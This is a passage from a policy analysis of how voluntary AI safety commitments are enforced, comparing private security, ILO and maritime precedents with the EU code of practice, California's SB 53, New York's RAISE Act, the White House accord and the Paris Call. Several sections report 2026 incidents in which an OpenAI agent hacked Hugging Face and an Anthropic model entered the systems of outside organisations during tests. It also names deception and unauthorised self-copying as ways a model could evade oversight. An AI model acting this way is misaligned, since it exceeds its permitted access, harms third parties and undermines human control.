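Private security companies accepted outside supervision after a series of scandals. In the best known, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Companies began signing an international code of conduct in 2010. In 2013, companies, governments and campaign groups founded an association in Geneva, ICoCA, to oversee the code.

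ICoCA's *Articles of Association* divide its members into three "pillars": companies, civil society organisations and governments. Each pillar has four of the twelve board seats, and a board decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each pillar. Companies therefore cannot impose a decision on the others, but three company directors together can block one. The directors listed by ICoCA include the chair of Saracen Uganda, one of that country's largest security companies.

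ICoCA's *Articles of Association* (2013) make the association responsible for overseeing how member companies perform, partly through external monitoring. It also certifies companies and handles complaints. Campaigners had pressed for this during the drafting. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association* said the code could be taken seriously only if there was a credible complaints procedure that was open to outsiders and could secure a remedy for victims.

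Companies join largely because customers want them to. The US State Department has required membership from bidders for its main contract to protect diplomats, and Swiss law requires security companies operating abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the code. If a member breaks the code, the board can demand corrective action, suspend the company or expel it. Expulsion is expensive for a company that guards embassies, but may cost little for one whose customers do not care about membership. Governments that buy large amounts of AI could likewise require their suppliers to join a similar code, though this would put less pressure on a developer that earned most of its revenue from the public.

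### Employers' votes in the International Labour Organization

Each country sends four delegates to the International Labour Organization's annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, and a new convention needs two-thirds of the vote to pass. If everyone votes, employers have a quarter of the votes, which is too few to defeat a convention alone. Without any workers' votes, they would need a little over a sixth of the government delegates to join them.

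The votes give employers' organisations a reason to take part, since a convention may become law in the countries where their members operate. But the votes create hardly any duties for companies, because conventions bind the states that ratify them, and a company that breaks the resulting law answers to a national labour inspector or court. Employers' and workers' organisations can bring a complaint against a government that fails to apply a convention it has ratified, but not against a company.

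The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 shows how a treaty can be enforced against foreign companies. Shipowners' and seafarers' representatives helped negotiate it. Countries that have ratified it can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious breaches, even if the ship's flag state has never joined. Enforcement therefore depends much more on the shipowner's need to use the port than on its consent to the rules.

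### The EU code of practice

The European Union also relies on market access, but combines it with a text that companies can choose to sign. The duties are in a statute, the AI Act, which applies to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. All developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

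The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet these duties. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that other companies have to show compliance in other ways. Refusing to sign therefore does not release a company from the Act.

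The European Commission wants someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, to sign the form. It then concentrates on checking whether the company follows the code. But breaking the code is not an offence by itself. To fine a company, the Commission has to find that the company infringed the Act or failed to cooperate with requests made under it.

The safety chapter contains its own version of the Seoul promise to halt. Under Measure 4.2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory may develop, market or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them and, as necessary, restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model. The company still sets its own criteria and makes the judgment, as it does under the Seoul text. But the code gives it much less room:

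- For the main risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, and the company must add a safety margin for error.
- The Commission's AI Office must receive an unredacted copy of the safety framework within five business days of its confirmation.
- Every revision must come with a log of what changed and why.
- Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a report justifying its decision and describing the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

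A regulator can therefore see the reasoning behind a release, which the Seoul text did not guarantee to anyone. If the reasoning is poor, the regulator can ask for more information or test the model.

In September 2026, the Commission's page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories were among them. xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright another way. The choice was odd because the framework xAI published in August 2025 allowed benefits to outweigh risks, which is hard to reconcile with that chapter.

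Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The pressure on companies comes mostly from the Act, and Meta did not lose access to the European market by refusing to sign the code.

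The Act provides two ways to make voluntary terms more binding. Article 56, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union. Under Article 93, a company that is discussing a systemic risk with the Commission can offer to take specific measures, which the Commission can make binding by a formal decision. Article 93 provides the most direct route in current AI law from a company's promise to an enforceable duty. The company makes the offer to a regulator that already has power over it, and both sides know which risk the offer concerns.

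### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a complaints tool and support from a panel of 60 independent experts. The staff is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the model evaluation unit at 36 people, while the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100.

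The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive another, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

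Attention then turned to the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

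*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by 6 December, which could begin that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The biggest legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research and testing carried out before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, an argument that some lawyers doubt. The code is broader, because its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But if the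 exemption covers these tests, the Commission could not fine either company for how it ran them. The cases may therefore decide whether the code's promises about internal conduct have any legal force.

The possible fines are large, but may not be large enough to deter a company. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping that fine, it could still expect to profit from releasing a model early whenever the early release was worth more than €300 million. A recall is a stronger threat because it would take away the revenue that made the early release attractive. The company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

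### An illustration: the Seoul promise as a contract

Suppose a developer and its home government turned the Seoul promise to halt into a contract, with the government as sponsor. No such contract exists, and the terms below are invented, though based on seabed mining and the EU code.

| Gap in the Seoul text | Contract term | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets its own threshold and can move it | The contract states the threshold, and both sides must agree to any change | The government agrees to loosen it to help a national champion |
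| The company judges the remaining risk | A jointly appointed evaluator estimates it, and the company halts unless the highest estimate is below the threshold | The evaluator misses a danger |
| "Deploy" is undefined | The halt covers release, internal use and further training | Internal use is hard to detect |
| There is no express duty to report promptly | The company reports a breach of the threshold within three days | The company avoids running a test that might reveal one |
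| There is no penalty | A court can order a halt, and the company owes a fixed sum for each day of breach | The government decides not to sue |

In the earlier virus example, the yearly risk was 4 per cent without safeguards, the threshold was 1 per cent, and the company could release the model because it thought the safeguards removed 80 per cent of the risk. Now suppose the evaluator thinks they remove between 70 and 85 per cent. The remaining risk is then between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent, so the company must wait until better safeguards or better evidence bring the highest estimate below 1 per cent.

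The contract would need to set the daily payment in advance. If no attack had happened, a government would struggle to prove that a breach had caused it any loss, so ordinary damages might be close to zero.

The company also needs a reason to sign. A mining company cannot lawfully explore the international seabed without a contract, and a vaccine manufacturer needs virus samples, but an AI developer can usually train a model without asking any government. The sponsor would have to offer something valuable, such as public computing power, large government orders, access to classified threat information or protection from some lawsuits. Otherwise, it would have to make a contract compulsory for large training runs.

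Other countries would gain little from the contract alone. Under the *Anglo-Iranian Oil* ruling, one government's contract with a company creates no duties to another government. France would have a claim against the United States for failing to enforce its contract with an American developer only if the two governments had a treaty in which each promised to supervise its own companies. Even then, under the Seabed Disputes Chamber's approach, a government that had supervised carefully would not be liable for everything the company did.

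A company might also move to a more lenient sponsor. Moving a frontier developer is harder than registering a mining subsidiary, because the developer needs data centres and scarce staff. But it could transfer its model weights or place its riskiest work in a foreign subsidiary, so the contract should cover the whole corporate group. Developers that have not signed a contract would still not be bound.

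If governments followed the Chamber's reasoning, they would have to pass a supporting statute as well. It could apply to every developer in the country, including those that refused to sign, so it would probably matter more than the contract. The contract would still be useful for technical details that change too quickly for a legislature, and for conduct abroad that the statute did not cover.

### Consumer and securities law

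Some public promises may already be enforceable because of what companies tell customers and investors. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business can be guilty of misleading consumers if it breaks a voluntary code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the business must have told consumers, for example in its marketing, that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

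Even if a court accepted the Seoul text as a code of conduct, only parts of it could pass this test. The promise to publish a safety framework by a fixed date is firm and easy to verify, unlike the promise to assess risks during training "as appropriate". It would also be hard to show that a missing framework affected someone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. The case would be stronger if the company had advertised its compliance as a reason to choose its product.

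American law is broader in some ways. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices. It has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, rejecting the company's argument that the statements were fully protected political speech. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

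By analogy, a developer would be open to a claim of deception if it said it had tested a model for biological risks before release when it had not. It would be much less open to that claim if it had run a poor test and sincerely believed the result. To show that a company's Seoul promise to halt was deceptive, a critic would usually have to show that the company never assessed the remaining risk or did not believe its own conclusion.

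Securities law can apply to the same statements if they mislead investors. After a dam collapse in Brumadinho, Brazil, killed 270 people in 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the mining company Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million. The SEC could act against a Brazilian company because Vale had sold securities in the United States. A foreign AI developer that raised money from American investors could face a similar claim.

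But a broken promise is not enough for an investor to win a typical American fraud case. The investor must show that the statement was false or misleading when the company made it, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that the investor lost money as a result. Courts often treat general statements, such as a commitment to responsible development, as too vague to support a fraud claim. A company that changes its safety framework openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, gives investors little basis to say it deceived them.

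Another problem with these laws is that a successful claim compensates investors or customers, while a dangerous model may harm people who are neither. A regulator might obtain an order against further false statements, but the company could comply by correcting its public description and continue using the model. Because a precise promise is easier to sue over than a vague one, a company's lawyers also have good reason to remove the dates, numbers and definitions that outsiders would need to check whether the company had kept its promise.

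## Do voluntary arrangements lead to law or take its place?

Unlike a pledge or contract, a statute can bind developers that refuse to sign. The value of a voluntary commitment therefore depends partly on whether it makes a statute more likely. Some supporters of the Seoul commitments expected companies to try out rules that legislatures would later adopt. Critics suspect that companies make promises to avoid legislation. Both accounts can be true of the same promise, because it may make a mild law more likely and a strict one less likely.

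### Promises as trial rules

A legislature that wants developers to manage severe risks has to decide which risks to cover, what evidence to ask for and how much to publish. If a dozen companies have already written safety frameworks under a loose promise, legislators can compare them, copy what works and define the words that caused disputes. Mingyan Liu discusses this route in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Non-binding rules are quick to draft, and companies that help write them have less reason to fight them. Liu also warns that governments may treat such rules as permanent and find, years later, that they have many commitments and no way to enforce them.

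A pledge can also change which laws a company wants. Suppose a testing pledge costs each signatory $15 million, while a rival that has not signed pays nothing. A law requiring the same testing might cost a signatory another $2 million for paperwork, but it would cost the rival the full $15 million. The signatory then has a good reason to support the law. Anthropic argued along these lines when it endorsed a California bill in September 2025, saying that without a common rule developers might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. But this reason applies only to laws that roughly match the pledge, not to a law that would cost the signatory $100 million.

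The United States moved quickly from voluntary commitments to a legal requirement in 2023. The companies that made commitments to the White House that July said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In October, President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump ended the requirement less than fifteen months later, when he revoked the order in January 2025.

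### Promises that head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) develops an economic theory of pre-emption by extending Stigler's account of regulation to companies that restrain themselves to prevent political action. It compares consumers who campaign for a law to a new firm entering a market. An established firm usually deters a newcomer by making entry less rewarding, for example by building more capacity than it needs. Companies deter a campaign by doing more for consumers than they otherwise would, so that the remaining gain from a law may be too small to justify the cost of campaigning for it.

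Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that companies cut releases more where membership was higher. The measure is reasonable, but places with many conservationists may also have customers, employees and neighbours who press companies directly, so some of the reductions could have had little to do with the threat of regulation.

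A company might sign a voluntary pledge to make a more expensive law less likely. Suppose a proposed law would cost the company 100 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, and a pledge would cost 15 and cut that chance to 10 per cent. The company's expected cost is 40 without the pledge and 25 with it (15 for the pledge plus 10 for the possible law), so it signs.

The public's position is different. If the law is worth 100 to the public, the pledge reduces the law's expected value from 40 to 10. The public gains only if the pledge itself is worth more than 30. More generally, let the pledge cut the chance of a law from *p* to *q*. If the pledge costs the company *k* and the law would cost it *C*, the company gains by signing when

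*k* < (*p* − *q*)*C*.

If the pledge is worth *v* to the public and the law is worth *B*, the public gains when

*v* > (*p* − *q*)*B*.

In this example, the 15 the company spends must produce more than 30 in benefits to everyone else, or more than two units of benefit per unit spent. The law would produce only one unit for each unit it cost the company. A pledge could still do better, since a developer may know cheaper ways to reduce a risk than a legislature does. But the company has no reason to spend more than it needs to satisfy legislators, who may accept something that does little for safety.

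Political costs can make a pledge better for the public than a law. If the pledge also saves the public 10 that it would have spent campaigning, the pledge has to be worth only a little more than 20. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included, so pre-empting a law does not always harm the public.

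In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether pledges reduce the demand for law, using experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This matters for AI because there are so few frontier companies that a single arrangement could include most of them. However, people who fear an AI catastrophe may be harder to reassure than people who want less pollution.

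Thomas Lyon, one of the economists behind the pre-emption theory, also offered a rival explanation for agreements in which some governments give companies publicity and modest technical help in return for meeting environmental goals. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) argues that these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones. It notes that they are fairly common even where there is no strong threat of regulation, so pre-emption cannot be the only motive.

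Lyon's explanation changes the calculation. If a law had only a 2 per cent chance of passing, a pledge could save the company at most 2, and the public would lose at most 2 from the reduced chance of a law. A company that still spent 15 on the pledge would need another reason, such as good publicity, favour with the government or a sincere wish to reduce the risk. To judge whether a pledge displaced a law, one therefore has to know how likely the law was beforehand.

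### From Seoul to California and New York

The best evidence that promises lead to law comes from two American states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Several of those duties closely resemble the Seoul commitments.

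| Seoul promise | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The company must publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | The framework must cover how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but the company chooses them |
| Protect unreleased model weights | The framework must cover this |
| Explain how outsiders help to assess risks, "if at all" | Reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators took part |
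| Publish changes of approach and the reasons | The company has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification |
| Do not develop or deploy a model above the threshold | There is no such duty, unless the company's own framework contains one |

California also usefully went beyond Seoul. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects whistleblowers, and the largest developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Seoul text had no express duty to report a danger promptly and was unclear about whether it covered internal use.

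Most importantly, the act does not require companies to promise to halt. A company must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which could include breaking a promise to halt. But the company can change the promise if it publishes its reasons, so enforcement gives companies an incentive to promise less. Anthropic and Meta both weakened their promises to pause within four months of the act taking effect. The act may not have caused these changes, since Anthropic's revised policy tied a pause to its competitors' conduct.

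In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but added that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The findings do not mention the Seoul summit. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores has argued for his Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act partly as a way to hold developers to safety plans they had already promised.

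The dates also suggest that SB 53 did not simply follow from the Seoul commitments, and that both probably drew on the same earlier ideas. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, introduced its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. That bill already called for written safety protocols and a means of shutting models down. Anthropic had published its first safety framework in September 2023. Biden's executive order, a month later, used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations as SB 53 and named weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human control among the dangers. The Seoul commitments seem to have added practical experience. By the time California legislated, 12 companies had published frameworks, so it was hard for the industry to argue that nobody could write one.

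New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting safety incidents, at 72 hours, and its act takes effect in January 2027. Newsom had vetoed a California bill with a comparable ban, SB 1047, in September 2024. Both states therefore wrote developers' promises to publish into law without adding a duty not to release a dangerous model.

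This is what one would expect if companies accept laws that match their existing practice and resist laws that go further. In August 2025, however, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The code is backed by a statute, but the federal testing agreements are voluntary, so part of OpenAI's proposal would have let a voluntary arrangement substitute for state law.

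Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face already cites California's 2025 act. The complaint relies mainly on an older computer fraud statute but uses the act to argue that an agent's autonomy is no defence. Whatever the court decides, lawyers can now cite a statute in court where they previously had only a summit pledge.

### The shared thresholds that governments promised

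In Seoul on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they would prepare proposals with companies, academics and civil society for discussion before the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to set the level at which risks became severe.

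The ministers agreed that two kinds of AI capability could pose severe risks. One was meaningful help for non-state groups in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Neither description set a measurable limit. To turn the first into a threshold, governments would have had to agree on a test, such as one measuring how much more often amateurs complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, and on what result was too high.

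Some preparatory work followed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, consulted the public on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. That November, the international network of AI safety institutes agreed general principles for assessing risks. But the statement that about 60 countries endorsed at the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no shared thresholds, so the governments missed their own deadline. The United States and Britain declined to endorse the statement. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and organisations called on governments to agree international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

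The failure also meant that the Seoul clause on home governments' agreements referred to nothing definite, so each company kept comparing its models with a limit it had chosen itself.

Politics is a simpler explanation for governments' inaction than complacency caused by the companies' promises. The American administration changed three weeks before the Paris summit, and the new one had little interest in common limits. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI at the following summit, in New Delhi. Some policymakers told Nolan that the shift from governance to commerce had begun in Paris.

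### The change of subject in New Delhi

If each summit built on the last, one would expect the promises on severe risk to become more precise over time. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies instead made two promises on other subjects. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced, leading developers and several Indian companies agreed to:

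- publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
- strengthen the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

Multilingual testing can improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Tamil. Data on how people use AI could help a legislature write employment or education policy. But neither commitment covers what a developer should do with a model that can help someone build a weapon. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had urgently discussed risks from child safety to loss of control in the corridors, and that none of this had reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was more hopeful and saw the commitments as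 a possible first step towards binding international agreements.

The New Delhi commitments are weak evidence that companies use voluntary commitments to pre-empt law, because no binding rule on severe risks was close to adoption there. India, the first host from the Global South, also had good reasons to care about language and employment. The commitments do show that a series of voluntary texts need not move steadily towards law, because each host can choose a new subject.

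Later texts returned to safety. The Paris declaration of November 2026 includes commitments on disclosure and shutdown. A few weeks later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting convened by King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes ten principles, including human control of AI systems and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the principles. It was unclear whether they were binding.

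### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a closer test, because the Senate had a binding alternative before it on the same day. The accord is a domestic American arrangement, but it is relevant here because all six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, and because their home government is best placed to turn those commitments into law.

Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

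1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

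The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, but it states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. By contrast, the accord provides for neither government access nor legal enforcement, and its auditor works for the company and reports to the company's board.

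Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat, so the outcome is little evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He was working with senators from both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. None of these reasons depended on the accord, which the White House released later that day.

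Other politicians' responses are better evidence that the accord took the place of law. House Speaker Mike Johnson, asked about regulation after the White House meeting, praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the mission accomplished. The accord gave these officials, at the least, a convenient answer to people who wanted a law.

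But this does not show that the voluntary arrangement prevented a federal law, which already looked unlikely. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found a similar lack of agreement. Pressure was growing, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Even so, a bill that needed the president's signature had poor prospects that month. This fits Lyon's account, in which governments use a weak tool when a strong one is politically out of reach.

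The companies' own positions also complicate the charge. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as increasingly urgent but met by political intransigence in Washington. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee more than any other developer did. A company that wanted to avoid all regulation would be unlikely to act this way in public. A company that accepts regulation might still prefer a mild federal law to a strict one, especially if the federal law replaced those of California and New York. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for some of the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety above their share price.

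The signatories and their supporters disagree about what comes next. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but finds other questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. The accord's wording is compatible with both views because "may make sense" commits nobody to proposing a law.

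### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates at first. A government task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the deadlines set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

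| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

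Fixed dates make the accord easier to check, as the Seoul deadline did for safety frameworks, but the tasks are modest. A company can meet all three December deadlines by making appointments and publishing a plan. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses a weaker verb for the board meeting, which the companies "aim" to hold, than for the internal standards. There is no public sign that the government will choose the auditors, approve the standards or publish the results.

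LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, while Stan says the pledges remain voluntary. Stan is more accurate legally, since the accord created no legal duty and nobody has announced a penalty for missing a date. But the government has other ways to apply pressure. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, has also chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a company that misleads consumers about its compliance. A company that misses a deadline will also have to explain the delay to an administration that buys its products and controls its exports.

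The voluntary deadlines could help bring about a law or take the place of one. Audits may reveal which controls work and give Congress a tested model for a law. But opponents of a law may also cite the audits to argue that the problem is already under control. LaCasse expects the new Congress, which Democrats will lead from January 2027, to debate AI safety again, and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have all put forward proposals. Gates wants a standalone AI regulator and mandatory safety disclosures.

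A federal statute could turn the accord into law and also displace stricter state law. Cruz and the Trump administration have both favoured overriding state AI laws. If Congress made the accord's four layers compulsory, gave no agency the power to inspect models and overrode the state acts, the companies' promises would have led to a law, but that law would have removed California's fines and incident reports, which go further than anything the six companies promised at the White House.

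## Whom do these arrangements reach, and whom do they leave out?

A US federal statute would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would give France or Kenya no say in what those companies build. Other governments have therefore approached developers directly, hoping that companies will sign agreements their own government will not. The best test of this approach so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The United States did not sign the call, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

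### What governments and companies promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company heads, researchers and experts, some of them by video. He wrote afterwards that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent evaluation of the most advanced models, faster warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. But only some passages in the text that Government.nl published commit all the signatories. Others apply only to "policy makers" or only to developers.

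| Subject | All signatories | Governments | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Build a common framework for testing, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and a public repository | Nothing separate | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support qualified outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Incident alerts | Share information and develop early warning systems | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Nothing separate |
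| Responsibility | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Recognise that laws need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders | Build shutdown mechanisms, and work on governance with independent oversight |

The developers promise to support outside evaluation, but only in ways that are appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic already give American government testers early access to their models, so they could arguably keep this promise without changing anything. The shared repository would be newer and probably more useful. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) points out that an authority could use comparable results to track risks across model versions. But the text contains no timetable for any of this and no penalty for failing to do it.

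The section on incidents opens with a general commitment to share information, but its details are weaker. Signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, reporting them in good time, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline and names no recipient. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and both companies signed in Paris. If something similar happened again, the general commitment would apply to OpenAI, but France would have no particular claim to a report.

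The most strongly worded clause, on responsibility, commits all signatories to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, overseen by the authorities that establish or recognise those standards. This depends on the authorities having standards to enforce. The United States had no compulsory federal safety standards for frontier models when its companies signed, so the clause gave them little to comply with at home. The clause also does not specify which countries' authorities count. On a broad reading, OpenAI would have to meet European standards for a model it offered in Europe, but the EU's AI Act already requires that.

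Governments made only one firm promise of their own, to provide the whistleblower channels. That promise is at least easy to check, by seeing whether employees have somewhere safe to report a danger.

### Companies that signed without their governments

The published lists offer some support for the claim that companies can join arrangements that their governments will not. The Prime Minister of Canada's list has six governments and ten companies, and only two of the companies, Cohere and Mistral AI, signed alongside their home governments. The other eight were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face from the United States, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. On the Dutch list, six of the nine companies signed without their home governments.

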